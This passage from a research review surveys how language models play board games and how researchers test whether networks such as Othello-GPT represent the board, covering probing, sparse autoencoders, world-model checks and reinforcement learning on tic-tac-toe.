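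Garrido Merchán reports six further construction attempts by models from three companies. Two by Grok 4.7 used rule-based networks of the same type, which mated in 1% and 2.5% of games with the rook against perfect defence, and in 10% and 14% with the queen. The full-board results varied more. Opus's Connect Four network won about 27% of its games against an opponent that looked four moves ahead, so a network of this kind can win some games against a searching program.

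These attempts also turned up two errors that a routine check would have missed. A second attempt by Claude Sonnet 5 wrongly treated it as illegal in chess for the lone king to capture an undefended rook. The program that supplied the reference answers had the same bug, so the network passed a check of every position for legal moves, and the error appeared only when the network played complete games. In another test, an open model with eight billion parameters submitted a Nim network without setting any of its weights, so the software filled them with random numbers each time it loaded the file. Over 50 loads, the legal-move rate ranged from 0% to 88%, so any single measurement would have been meaningless.

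### Do language models use the lookahead they write down?

Unlike the ladder's networks, reasoning models can look ahead. Before answering, they write out a *chain of thought*, which in a game often includes lines such as "if I go here, they have to block there". Such a line could decide the move or have little to do with it.

In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied language models playing four-in-a-row on a board of four rows and nine columns. Unlike in Connect Four, a piece can go on any empty square. Twenty-seven models played 1,404 games against one another. For the fourteen models whose full reasoning was available, GPT-5 converted each piece of reasoning into a tree of the moves and replies it mentioned. On 140 examples that a person also converted, GPT-5's tree was identical to the person's 75% of the time,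 and most of the mismatches were small.

Models that considered more candidate moves won more often. Once the researchers accounted for this, looking further ahead made no detectable difference. On average, the models looked between 1 and 3.5 moves ahead, counting each player's move separately. An earlier study estimated that human players of the same game looked four to six moves ahead, but it inferred this from their choices because people's search can't be observed directly.

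Chen and colleagues then tried to predict each move from the tree. They scored positions with a formula that counted features such as two or three pieces in a row, and compared two ways of using it. The full-tree version scored the positions at the ends of the written lines and worked backwards by minimax. The shallow version scored only the position right after each candidate move. The shallow version predicted moves better for all 13 models with enough data. It was correct on 1,236 turns where the full-tree version was wrong, and the reverse happened on 512 turns.

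This comparison has a weakness because minimax assumes that the tree contains the opponent's best reply, but these trees contain only the replies that the model wrote down. The full-tree version may have predicted badly because the trees were incomplete, even if the models did use the deeper moves.

In a second experiment, the researchers avoided this problem by deleting parts of three models' reasoning and letting each model choose again.

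- Deleting only the final statement of the decision changed the move on at most 2.1% of turns.
- Deleting everything about the chosen move as well changed it on 32.0%, 38.8% and 60.2% of turns, depending on the model.
- Deleting the longest discussion of a rejected move instead changed it on at most 1.2%.
- Restoring only the paragraphs about the chosen move and its immediate consequences brought the figures down to 4.1%, 2.5% and 4.5%.
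- Restoring the deeper lines as well lowered them only slightly further, to 3.7%, 2.1% and 2.4%.

The reasoning clearly affected the move, and the deeper lines seem to have contributed little once the rest of the reasoning was present. But the restored paragraphs could still contain a conclusion the model reached by looking further ahead, such as a remark that the move wins. Deleting the deeper lines would then not undo their effect. The experiment therefore shows that the models didn't need the deeper text to repeat their choice, but it doesn't show that the text never influenced them.

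The study also measured strength by games won against other models, without exact values, so it can't show whether the deeper lines were correct or whether following them would have led to better moves. Chen and colleagues point out that ignoring an unreliable calculation may be sensible. By repeating the experiment in Connect Four, researchers could check each written line against a solver and see whether the models ignore good lookahead or only bad lookahead.

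### A program with verified rules that still lost

Another way to get lookahead is to have a language model write a game's rules as a program and let ordinary search software do the planning. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) examines how researchers decide that such a program is good enough. The "world model" in the title is this program, not a representation inside the language model. Researchers usually test the program by playing some random games and accept it if it predicts every move's outcome correctly.

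This worked in small games. For tic-tac-toe, Aguilar Martín compared a program that had passed the random test with the true rules in all 5,478 reachable positions and found no differences that could affect play.

To find a case where the test fails, the study added a tie-break to a chess-like game on a five-by-five board. If neither side has won after 100 moves, counting each player's move separately, the side with more pieces wins. This rule decides about half of games between competent players but only about 2.5% of random games, which usually end much sooner.

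The main experiment used a hand-written program of the game's rules that left out the tie-break, as a stand-in for one written by a language model. The program was right in at least 98% of the positions that came up in its own search. When search software using this program played 2,400 games against the same software with the full rules, it scored 40.4%, counting a draw as half a win. The score was 49.5% when both sides had the full rules.

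GPT-5.4-mini then wrote 20 programs from a description that omitted the tie-break. Nine passed the test, all because the tie-break hadn't decided any of the sampled games. Those nine scored 34.5%, compared with 47.1% for programs it wrote from the complete rules, so the lower scores came mostly from the missing rule rather than careless programming. Showing the models more example moves did not lead them to infer the rule.

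The risk can be calculated. If a rule affects a random game with probability r, a test of N random games misses it with probability (1 − r)ᴺ, and so:

expected harm = cost in play × (1 − r)ᴺ

With r = 0.0253 and 40 test games, the chance of missing the rule is about 36%. Multiplying this by the 9.1 percentage points lost when the rule is missed gives an expected harm of about 3.3 points. With 200 test games, the chance of a miss falls below 1%. The formula covers only the risk that the rule never comes up in the test games, not the risk that it comes up and a model still programs it wrongly.

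The same problem can affect any test that averages over random positions. A language model could choose well in 98% of them and still lose most of its games if good opponents steer towards the other 2%. If a game is small enough, a researcher can avoid this by testing every position. Otherwise, the test should include random positions, positions from strong play, and some complete games.

### How well current models play

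In 2024, small language models often could not finish a game of tic-tac-toe. Before Nagar and Tan trained it, Qwen2.5-1.5B, released that year, forfeited 121 of its 160 games in their tests by giving an illegal or unreadable move.

Models have improved since then, but most of those tested in 2026 still make mistakes. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (August 2026) tested cheaper and mid-range models at tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent. None played perfectly, even with high reasoning effort. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, made about one mistake per 200 moves. The others made four to twelve per 100, and several occasionally failed to produce a legal move.

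Such error rates matter more over a whole game, because one mistake is enough to lose to a perfect opponent. A player who moves first makes up to five moves. If mistakes were equally likely on each move, a model with a 4% error rate would make at least one mistake in about 18% of its games, compared with about 47% for a model with a 12% error rate and about 2.5% for Gemini 3 Flash.

The models did better at Nim. Several played it perfectly, although the smaller ones missed some winning moves. The models may have learned Bouton's binary rule from their training data.

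The same paper tested the strongest group of models on Connect Four against an opponent that used *Monte Carlo tree search*, which judges moves by playing out many simulated games and is strong but not perfect. None of the models won a game. They made 10.3 moves on average before losing, whereas a game between perfect players lasts until the 41st move, or at least 20 moves each. A model that moved first began with a winning position, so its loss proves that it gave away at least 2 in value. When a model moved second, the loss alone doesn't prove it made a mistake, because even perfect play would have lost to a perfect opponent. These results don't cover models released after August.

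Aguilar Martín found a similar weakness in smaller models. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5-nano each played 30 games of tic-tac-toe and 30 of Connect Four against search software that used rules the same model had written. GPT-5.4-mini won two of its tic-tac-toe games and drew ten, and GPT-5-nano won one and drew eight. Together they won one of their 60 Connect Four games.

In these matches, a language model that chose its own moves lost to search software using rules the same model had written down. Claude Sonnet 5 went further in the ladder experiment and produced networks that play tic-tac-toe and a small version of Connect Four without error. A score for direct play is therefore a poor guide to what a model can do when allowed to write and run code, so the two need separate tests.

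## Testing whether a model represents the board

A model that almost always makes legal moves might keep an internal record of the board and update it after every move, or it might rely only on patterns in the list of moves. Researchers can't tell which from the legal-move rate alone, so they look for the board in the model's activations and compare what they find with the exact board state.

### Othello-GPT

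Most of this work uses Othello-GPT, a small network introduced in *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) and trained only on lists of Othello moves. In Othello, players place discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and every trapped disc then changes colour. If A1 holds a black disc and B1 and C1 hold white ones, Black can play D1 and turn both black. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colours of other discs, which may have changed several times since the players placed them.

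The network receives each game as a series of up to 60 tokens, each standing for the square played in one move. There are 60 different tokens because the four centre squares are already full when the game starts. The input does not include the rules, the colours or the layout of the board, not even the fact that B4 is next to C4.

Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 games from human championships. On games that neither had seen, the top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time for the random-game model, 5.17% for the championship model and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, they also trained a version without any games that open on C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed about a quarter of the game tree, but the error rate was still only 0.02%.

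These experiments need the exact board state but not the solution of Othello. The random-game model learned to spread its predictions evenly over the legal moves, not to choose good ones, so it could represent every square correctly and still lose from a winning position.

### Reading the board from the activations

Li and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of the 64 squares, in four steps:

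1. Replay the games with an ordinary program and record what is on the square after each move.
2. Run the same games through the trained network, without changing its weights, and save the 512 activations at one layer.
3. Train a classifier to predict from those 512 numbers whether the square is black, white or empty.
4. Test the classifier on positions it did not train on and count how often it disagrees with the record.

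They repeated this for all eight layers with two kinds of probe. If x is the list of activations, the linear probe computes Wx, which gives one score for each of the three answers. The nonlinear probe computes W₁ReLU(W₂x), which lets it combine activations in more complicated ways. Training sets the weights, and each probe gives the answer with the highest score. The table shows the lowest error rate across the layers for each kind of probe. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong about 53% of the time.

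| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained network does better than 53% because even random weights preserve some information about the moves. The linear probes barely improved on that, but the nonlinear probes did much better, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board in a nonlinear form. They also edited this representation, and the predicted moves changed to suit the new board, which is evidence that the network uses the representation.

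A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the linear probes had done badly because of their labels. Othello-GPT predicts Black's and White's moves in turn, and the rules are the same for both, so whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player to move. Nanda and colleagues therefore labelled each square as mine, yours or empty from that player's side. On the random-game model, linear probes with these labels reached 99.6% accuracy. With black, white and empty as the labels, linear probes never exceeded 75.0% and nonlinear probes reached 98.7%. A baseline that guessed the most common content of each square at each move number was right 61.8% of the time.

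A little algebra explains why the labels matter so much. Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player to move and −1 for an opposing disc. Let t be +1 when it is Black's turn and −1 when it is White's. The colour c, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is then

c = m × t

A linear probe adds up its inputs with fixed weights. It can read m, but it can't multiply m by t, so it fails to recover the colour even if the activations contain both numbers. A nonlinear probe can approximate the multiplication. A probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that information is missing, because the researchers may have described the board differently from the way the network stores it.

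Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own eight-layer network and got almost the same result, 99.5% when squares were labelled mine, yours or empty and 75.8% when they were labelled by colour. Both teams also found that many of the network's attention heads, the components that collect information from earlier tokens, attend to only one player's moves, which fits a representation organised around the two players. Nanda and colleagues could also read from the activations which discs the latest move had flipped.

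### Floors and ceilings

An accuracy of 99% needs a baseline for comparison. The moves completely determine the board, so a sufficiently powerful probe could in principle learn to replay the game from the list of moves and get a perfect score, even if the network hadn't computed the board itself. Even a simple probe can get many squares right without tracking flips, for example by identifying empty squares, since a square stays empty until someone plays there.

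Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes measuring every probe score against two other numbers. The *floor* is the accuracy that a classifier can reach from a simple summary of the input, without the network. The *ceiling* is the accuracy that the full input allows. The adjusted score is the share of the gap between them that the probe recovers:

U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe scores 0 if it does no better than the simple summary and 1 if it reaches the ceiling. In Othello the ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. The formula then has the same form as the correction for lucky guesses used in scoring moves, with the floor in place of chance.

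Garg tested the released random-game model on 1,000 new games of random legal play, using eight positions from each game and all 64 squares. The summaries for the floor came in three versions, each adding to the one before. The simplest contains only the move number and the square's location. The next also records whether one of the last four moves was on that square, which player made it, and how far the square is from the latest move. The richest adds whether anyone has played on the square, who did, and how long ago. It describes the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour, so any accuracy above this floor has to come from information about flips.

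| Summary used for the floor | Floor | U, linear probe for colours | U, nonlinear probe for colours | U, linear probe for mine and yours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and square | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Recent moves added | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Who placed each disc added | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.45 | 0.92 |

The floors are for the colour labels. Those for mine and yours are the same except in the last row, where the floor is 0.81. In that row, the linear probe for mine and yours scored 0.986:

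(0.986 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.93

Garg's figure of 0.92 comes from unrounded values, so Nanda and colleagues' version of the claim holds up best. In their version, Othello-GPT represents the board linearly from the side of the player to move, and this representation includes the effects of flips.

The linear probe for colours scored 0.745, which is below the richest floor. About 46% of the squares were empty, so a classifier that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc at random would be right about 73% of the time. The linear probe had learned little more than which squares were empty. This is consistent with Li and colleagues, who had already reported that it failed.

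Their successful nonlinear probes are a harder case. Garg's version recovered only 45% of the gap, but it was trained on fewer positions than the original, about 4,700 per square, and scored 0.892 compared with Li and colleagues' 0.983. Putting 0.983 into the formula with Garg's richest floor gives a U of about 0.9. This figure is rough because the test positions were different, but it suggests that the shortage of training data explains much of the low result. Garg also says that these scores are lower bounds because of the limited training data.

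The choice of floor is somewhat debatable. None of Garg's summaries includes a guess about flips, and adding one by rule of thumb would raise the floor and lower U. A high U also does not show that the network uses the information. Hazineh and colleagues trained several small networks, the smallest of which had one layer and one attention head and chose legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes could read the board from one-layer networks about as well as from the first layer of the eight-layer network, where accuracy was 90.8%. Editing the board inside a four-layer network changed its predictions to match, but doing so in a one-layer network did not. The one-layer networks therefore lacked a world model, because they did not use the board that probes could read to choose their moves.

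### One world model or many local rules

A program that implements Othello applies one procedure to every square and every direction. A network could instead learn hundreds of separate shortcuts, each for a particular pattern on particular squares. Either approach could produce a correct board in ordinary games, but the shortcuts are more likely to fail in positions unlike the training games. This is why researchers argue about which description fits Othello-GPT.

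The evidence for local rules comes from individual neurons, the units inside each layer. In 2024 Lin and colleagues described a neuron in an early layer that marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if the latest move was A4 and both B4 and C4 hold discs. This rule is often right, but it is a shortcut, because the move on A4 may have flipped discs only along another line.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched for such rules automatically by training a decision tree for each neuron. The tree predicts the neuron's activation from the answers to up to four successive yes-or-no questions, which could be about the contents of any square, the latest move or the discs that move flipped. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, the tree accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activation. Some of these neurons become active when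 a move is legal along a particular diagonal.

Singh and colleagues then checked whether the trees describe what the neurons do. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when they replaced the well-explained neurons with the outputs of their trees, but its accuracy fell sharply when they removed those neurons, especially in layers 5 and 6.

In a finer test, the researchers examined one pattern at a time. For each of the 60 playable squares, they picked two patterns that would each make a move there legal, such as a particular diagonal and a particular row. They switched off the neurons whose trees responded to the diagonal, for example, and compared positions where only the diagonal made the move legal with positions where only the row did. The probability of the move fell to less than 1% of its original value in 5.8% of the diagonal cases and 1.5% of the row cases. Without the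 12 squares next to the centre, the figures were 7.7% and 0.76%, a tenfold difference. The neurons clearly have an effect specific to their pattern. But in more than nine cases out of ten, the move kept more than 1% of its probability, so the network must have other ways of recognising that it is legal. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and that four-level trees can't capture rules with more conditions.

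A network can rely on local rules both to build a board representation and to use it, so these results do not show that the network lacks one. The trees take the board as input, and they worked about as well when Singh and colleagues supplied the board that probes read from the network's own activations. The rules in layers 5 and 6 describe how the network gets from the board to the legal moves. The neuron that Lin and colleagues found suggests that earlier layers also use shortcuts to work out the board.

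Nanda and colleagues had noticed signs of more than one mechanism. They recorded the earliest layer at which the probes got all 64 squares right, and the earliest at which the network's top predictions were exactly the legal moves. From about move 30 onwards, the predictions were sometimes right at an earlier layer than the board was, and this became more common as the game went on. Late in the game there are few empty squares and many of them are legal moves, so the network may not need the whole board. It still uses the board to some extent, since editing its representation of the board in late positions changed the predictions as expected.

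### Testing whether the board is coherent

Finding local rules inside a network does not show how well they fit together. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, using only the model's predictions. They argue that legal next moves are weak evidence that a model represents the board. In a version of Connect Four where play continues until the board is full, the only illegal move is to drop a disc into a full column. If the columns are 1,000 squares high, a program that picks columns at random will make a legal move more than 99% of the time. The program keeps no record of the board, but only long sequences of moves reveal this.

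They therefore check longer continuations in two ways:

- *Compression*: if two lists of moves lead to the same board, the model should accept the same continuations after both.
- *Distinction*: if two lists lead to different boards, the model should accept continuations after one that it rejects after the other, and these should be the ones that the rules also separate.

The compression test in Othello used pairs of openings that reach the same board. The model generated 30 complete continuations of the first opening, and it passed if it also gave every move in those continuations a probability of at least 1% after the second opening. The distinction test has two scores. *Precision* is the share of the differences in the model's predictions that are real, and *recall* is the share of the real differences that the model's predictions reflect.

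The researchers also replaced some of each model's moves during play with random legal ones, which they call detours. The last column below gives the share of games that stayed legal when 10% of the moves were detours.

| Othello-GPT version | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Legal games with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 97% |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 5% |

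The random-game model passes almost perfectly and the championship model fails, although both produced only legal games without detours. Vafa and colleagues say that older tests rate the two models similarly. This somewhat understates the difference found by Li and colleagues, whose nonlinear probes had an error rate of 9.4% on the championship model and 1.7% on the random-game model. The coherence tests do show a much larger difference.

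The compression score of zero may exaggerate the championship model's problems. That model learned to predict what experts play, so it may give a legal but poor move a probability near 1%, and a tiny change could push the move below the cut-off. One such slip is likely over 30 complete games. But the model also failed the detour test, which doesn't depend on a cut-off. Replacing 1% of the moves with random ones reduced the share of its games that were legal to 66%.

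It is less clear why the two models differ. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes such differences to the data. Experts avoid most positions, so a model can predict their moves without learning the whole structure of the game, whereas a model trained on random games largely has to learn it. But the random-game model also had about 180 times as many training games as the championship model. These experiments did not compare equal numbers of random and expert games, so the amount of data could explain part of the gap. *Agentic Large Language Models* also distinguishes a weak sense of "world model", in which the state can be read from the activations, from a strong sense, in which the representation must also be coherent, affect the output and support generalisation to new situations. Its example of the strong sense is an Othello model trained on enough random games.

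### Do other models learn the same board?

All the results so far concern small networks built for one game. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 with about seven billion parameters each, on the same two collections of games. After training on all the random games, every model chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. This second task requires a model to take its own first move into account but not to plan ahead, although Yuan and Søgaard interpret it as a test of longer-term planning. Earlier training on ordinary language usually made the models slightly worse at Othello.

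Yuan and Søgaard looked for a shared world model by learning a mapping from one model's activations to another's and measuring how similar the two sets were after mapping. They avoided probes because probes can pick up accidental correlations. Similarity ranged from 69% to 97%, and they present this as stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probing results.

This conclusion goes too far. The models in the comparison had trained on only 20,000 games. The most similar pair, BART and Mistral, reached 97.2% on the random games, but with that amount of training their top choices were illegal about 32% and 34% of the time. Two models can evidently be very similar without either having learned the board properly, perhaps because both store the list of moves similarly. The error rates do show that large models from different families can learn to make legal moves. Showing that they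 represent the board would require comparing their activations with the exact board state, as Li and colleagues did.

### Does the board help a model learn something new?

A person who understands the board in Othello can use that knowledge to answer other questions, such as which player has more discs along the edge. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether trained networks can do the same. They randomly assigned each board a label of 0 or 1, trained the network a little further on 100 labelled examples, and looked at the labels it predicted for other lists of moves. They repeated this with 100 different sets of labels.

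If the network generalises from the board, it should always give the same label to two lists of moves that lead to the same board, and often give different labels to lists that lead to different boards. Each property has a score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

| Transformer | Same board, same label | Different boards, different labels |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Trained on Othello | 0.703 | 0.624 |

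Vafa and colleagues tested a transformer, the type of network that includes Othello-GPT and most language models. Training on 20 million games had not made it treat identical boards more consistently, and had made it worse at telling different boards apart. The researchers also trained networks to output the board itself. The networks' boards were often wrong but still had the right set of legal moves. Networks also tended to give similar labels to different boards with the same legal moves. The researchers conclude that the networks retain only enough of the board to determine which moves are legal.

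This result is compatible with the probes' 99.6% accuracy because the two experiments measure different things. Nanda and colleagues' probes needed around 100,000 games to learn where the board is represented in the activations. Further training on 100 examples changes whatever is easiest to change in the network, which may not be the board representation. A network may therefore use an accurate board representation to predict moves, even if that representation has little effect on what the network learns next.

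There are also reasons to read the scores cautiously. All the test positions came from 210 openings of ten moves each, made by reordering moves that lead to one chosen board, so the boards were very alike. A network that represented every square but gave similar boards similar labels would lose points for failing to separate them. The score for identical boards doesn't have this problem, and training on Othello raised it in four of the five types of network tested, in one case from 0.228 to 0.632, but not in the transformer. The networks were also not the original Othello-GPT, and some may have learned the game less well, since the paper gives their rate of legal moves as about 90% in one place and nearly 100% in another.

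The scores seem to measure something useful, because networks that scored higher were also better at learning new tasks that depend on the board, such as identifying which colour has more discs. A high probe score alone does not guarantee that a network will learn such tasks well.

### Grading sparse autoencoders

Probes can find only what researchers train them to look for. Sparse autoencoders don't have this limit, but someone has to judge the features they produce. Karvonen and colleagues used the exact board state for this, with their list of yes-or-no questions about each square as the answer key. They scored each autoencoder in two ways, both based on the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

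F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*Coverage* measures whether the autoencoder has a single feature for each item on the list. For an item such as "there is a knight on f3", the researchers treat every feature as a detector that is on when its activation exceeds some threshold, calculate its F1 score, and keep the highest score. Coverage is the average of these highest scores over all the items.

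*Board reconstruction* measures how much of a position the features reveal together. The researchers use one set of games to find the features that identify some item with at least 95% precision. On new games, they fill in the board from whichever of these features are on and calculate the F1 score for each position.

Suppose a knight is on f3 in 200 positions, and a feature is on in 100 positions, 96 of which have the knight on f3. The feature's precision is 0.96 and its recall is 0.48, so its F1 score is 0.64 and it earns only partial credit for coverage. It is still precise enough to count for board reconstruction, and if another feature detects the knight in the remaining positions, the two together can score almost perfectly. An autoencoder that splits one fact about the board among several features will therefore do better on reconstruction than on coverage.

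Karvonen and colleagues used both measures to test a new training method, *p-annealing*, which gradually changes the penalty on feature activity so that it comes closer to counting the active features. The method improved scores on both measures and on the older ones that need no answer key. These results come from chess and Othello models and don't establish whether such autoencoders are useful for language models.

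The results also depend on the list of questions. As the history of the Othello probes shows, an autoencoder that had correctly found features for "mine" and "yours" would score poorly on a list that covered only black and white. A list of squares also omits features that detect a legal diagonal, although Singh and colleagues found neurons that do this. They have released a tool that finds the neurons for a given pattern, so that other researchers can check whether their methods recover the same ones. The tool extends the answer key from the contents of the board to the network's calculations, but these added answers come from approximate decision trees and are less certain than the exact board state.

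## What training on correct moves changes inside a model

Othello-GPT was trained only on lists of moves. Most language models learn from ordinary text first, and developers then use reinforcement learning to improve them at tasks whose answers a program can check. If a model's scores rise, it may have learned to work out the answers, or only which cues in the prompt tend to go with which answers. Nagar and Tan used tic-tac-toe to find out which, because they could label every position with its best moves and the concepts a player might use to find them.

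### Rewarding the best move

The researchers trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and a Llama 3.2 model with one billion. Each prompt described one of the 5,478 reachable boards in words, row by row. The model wrote some reasoning and then a number, from 1 to 9 for a move by X and from 10 to 18 for a move by O.

The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model answer each prompt several times. It then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The main experiment rewarded best moves, legal moves and the right format. The models did best when they had first trained on legal moves alone.

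The researchers split the boards into training and test sets in two ways. The first split was random, so every test board had at least one rotated or mirrored copy in the rest of the data. The second kept each of the 765 groups of symmetric boards together, so a model never trained on any version of a test board.

The table shows how often each model chose a best move after the random division. The untrained models had to use the same answer template as the trained ones.

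| Model | Untrained | Trained | Trained, X and O replaced | Trained, board drawn in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 8.0% | 75.6% | 70.1% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.4% | 42.1% | 37.7% | 37.3% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 8.0% | 27.3% | 26.2% | 22.6% |

Learning the answer format can't explain these gains, because the template was the same before and after training. But the starting scores were so low mainly because the untrained models rarely gave a legal move, so a player that picks legal moves at random is a fairer comparison. On boards with at least five legal moves, such a player scored 39%. The largest model scored 64% and the other two scored 33% and 32%, so only the largest clearly learned to choose between legal moves.

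That model scored 77.1% on test boards and 78.7% on training boards, so it had not simply memorised the answers. When the symmetric boards stayed together, the figures were 71.9% and 72.9%.

### Redrawing and turning the board

The largest model did much worse when the board was drawn with text characters instead of described in words. Nagar and Tan's summary gives a fall from 73% to 44%, although their detailed results show 75.6% and 50.3% for the best version. Replacing X and O with random characters lowered the model's score by only about five points. They conclude that the model relies on the wording of the prompt to read the board.

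One version of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 34.6% with the usual prompt and 34.1% under each of the three changes. These similar scores may not mean the model is more robust, since a model whose answers hardly depended on the board would produce the same pattern.

Rotating the board gave a clearer result. If a model treats a rotated board as the same position, its moves on the two boards should correspond. The largest model's moves corresponded for 56.7% of pairs from groups it had trained on and 57.7% of pairs from groups it had not. Some boards have several best moves, so moves that don't correspond could both be right. For pairs with a single best move on each board, the figures were 60.0% and 62.7%. Weak play alone can't explain the mismatches, because a model that made the same mistakes on every rotated copy would score 100%. The board's orientation partly determined whether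 this model found the best move.

### Tracing four concepts through training

Nagar and Tan then looked for four concepts in the activations: whose turn it is, the stage of the game, the strategic situation and the symmetry group. A model can get the first two by counting pieces. The minimax program identifies the strategic situation, such as a guaranteed win or a threat that the player must block.

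They trained sparse autoencoders on general web text rather than tic-tac-toe, so that the features would not simply mirror the small set of boards. They passed the activations for each board through an autoencoder, reduced the result to a two-dimensional map and measured how well each concept separated the boards along the map's main axis:

F = variation between groups / variation within groups

Both quantities are adjusted for the number of groups and boards. A high F for turn, for example, means boards with X to move lie far from boards with O to move, relative to the spread within each group. As a check, the researchers trained probes directly on the activations, without an autoencoder or a map. The probe scores below run from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. All figures are for the largest model's middle layers.

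| Concept | F before training | F after training | Probe before | Probe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 5,285 | 316 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stage of the game | 274 | 2,330 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Strategic situation | 82 | 194 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Symmetry group | 26 | 12 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

F for turn fell 17-fold, yet probes could still read the turn perfectly, so F measures how prominent a concept is rather than whether the information is present. The rise in the prominence of game stage is less certain than the fall in the prominence of turn. Along the largest direction of variation in the raw activations, the share due to turn fell from 0.151 to 0.062, but the share due to stage stayed near 0.20.

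Nagar and Tan conclude that training made the model rely more on cues in the prompt and did not give it new strategic concepts. The flat probe scores offer only limited support for the second claim, because the researchers read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. As they acknowledge, the probes would not detect threats that the model worked out while writing. The scores show only that training didn't lead the model to work out more of the strategic situation while reading the board.

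Knowing whose turn it is and how many pieces are on the board doesn't tell a player where to move, so these two cues alone can't account for a score 24 points above chance on open boards. The model must also have used the contents of the squares. Both before and after training, the researchers found clusters of boards that shared a line pattern, such as a top row with one empty square. Simple rules based on such patterns, like completing a line of two, could explain much of the improvement. These rules would resemble the local rules in Othello-GPT more than a search through the game.

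### Which activations affect the move

To find out which activations affect the model's choice, Nagar and Tan made 100 pairs of boards that differed only in the position of one opposing piece. Each board had a single best move, which was different for the two boards in a pair. They ran the model on one board and, at the point where it gives its answer, replaced the activations in one layer with those from the other board.

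- With no replacement, the model played the other board's best move in 10 of the 100 cases.
- With a replacement at layer 25 of 28, it did so in 66.
- Replacements at layers 13, 17 and 21 made no difference.
- Activations from an unrelated board, used instead of the paired one, carried that board's move over in only 12 cases.

By layer 25, the activations at the answer contain information about the particular board that helps determine the move. The result for the earlier layers is weaker evidence because the researchers left other tokens unchanged, such as those describing the squares, and the information may still have been stored there at that depth.

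They also shifted the activations along the direction that separates X's turns from O's. The model never switched to the other player's move numbers, so this direction alone does not control the move.

Another test used 5,000 boards that no game can reach, including some with impossible numbers of pieces. Probes at every layer perfectly distinguished these boards from legal ones, but the model suggested moves on them as usual. Training had never rewarded it for rejecting a board, and a wrong piece count is easy to detect, so Nagar and Tan present the result only as an illustration that a model can hold information without acting on it.

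The model's written reasoning is no more reliable as a guide to how it chooses. Nagar and Tan give this position as an example of explicit planning, with O to move:

```
O  O  X
X  X  6
7  O  X
```

The model wrote that O "should play in (1,2) to force a win", meaning square 6. The paper correctly notes that the move is optimal, but O is already lost because X threatens to win on both 6 and 7, and O can block only one. Either block would therefore have counted as optimal, and the plan to force a win could not work.

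### Would larger models or other labels change the result?

Larger models cope much better with a change of notation. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* disguised tic-tac-toe as a game in which players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. It is the same game because the numbers fit into a square whose rows, columns and diagonals all have that sum:

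```
2  7  6
9  5  1
4  3  8
```

In a harder version, every number was five higher and the target was 30. Four of the six models tested played this version at least as well as ordinary tic-tac-toe. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, for example, chose an optimal move 99.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% in ordinary tic-tac-toe, although the name "tic-tac-toe" appeared in only about a quarter of its reasoning summaries. GPT-5 nano's rate fell from 88.0% to 78.5%, and GPT-OSS's fell from 90.1% to 77.9%. The strongest group of models, which included GPT-5.4, played ordinary tic-tac-toe almost perfectly.

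Nagar and Tan's finding about notation therefore doesn't extend to larger models in general. These models also wrote longer reasoning and had different training, so size may not explain the difference. No one examined their internal representations, so we don't know whether they represent strategic concepts that the small models lack.

Some larger models still have trouble with forks, moves that create two winning threats at once. *TTT-Bench* (2025) tested open reasoning models on four games similar to tic-tac-toe. QwQ-32B, one of the best, found immediate wins in 63% to 98% of positions, depending on the game, but forks in only 37% to 82%.

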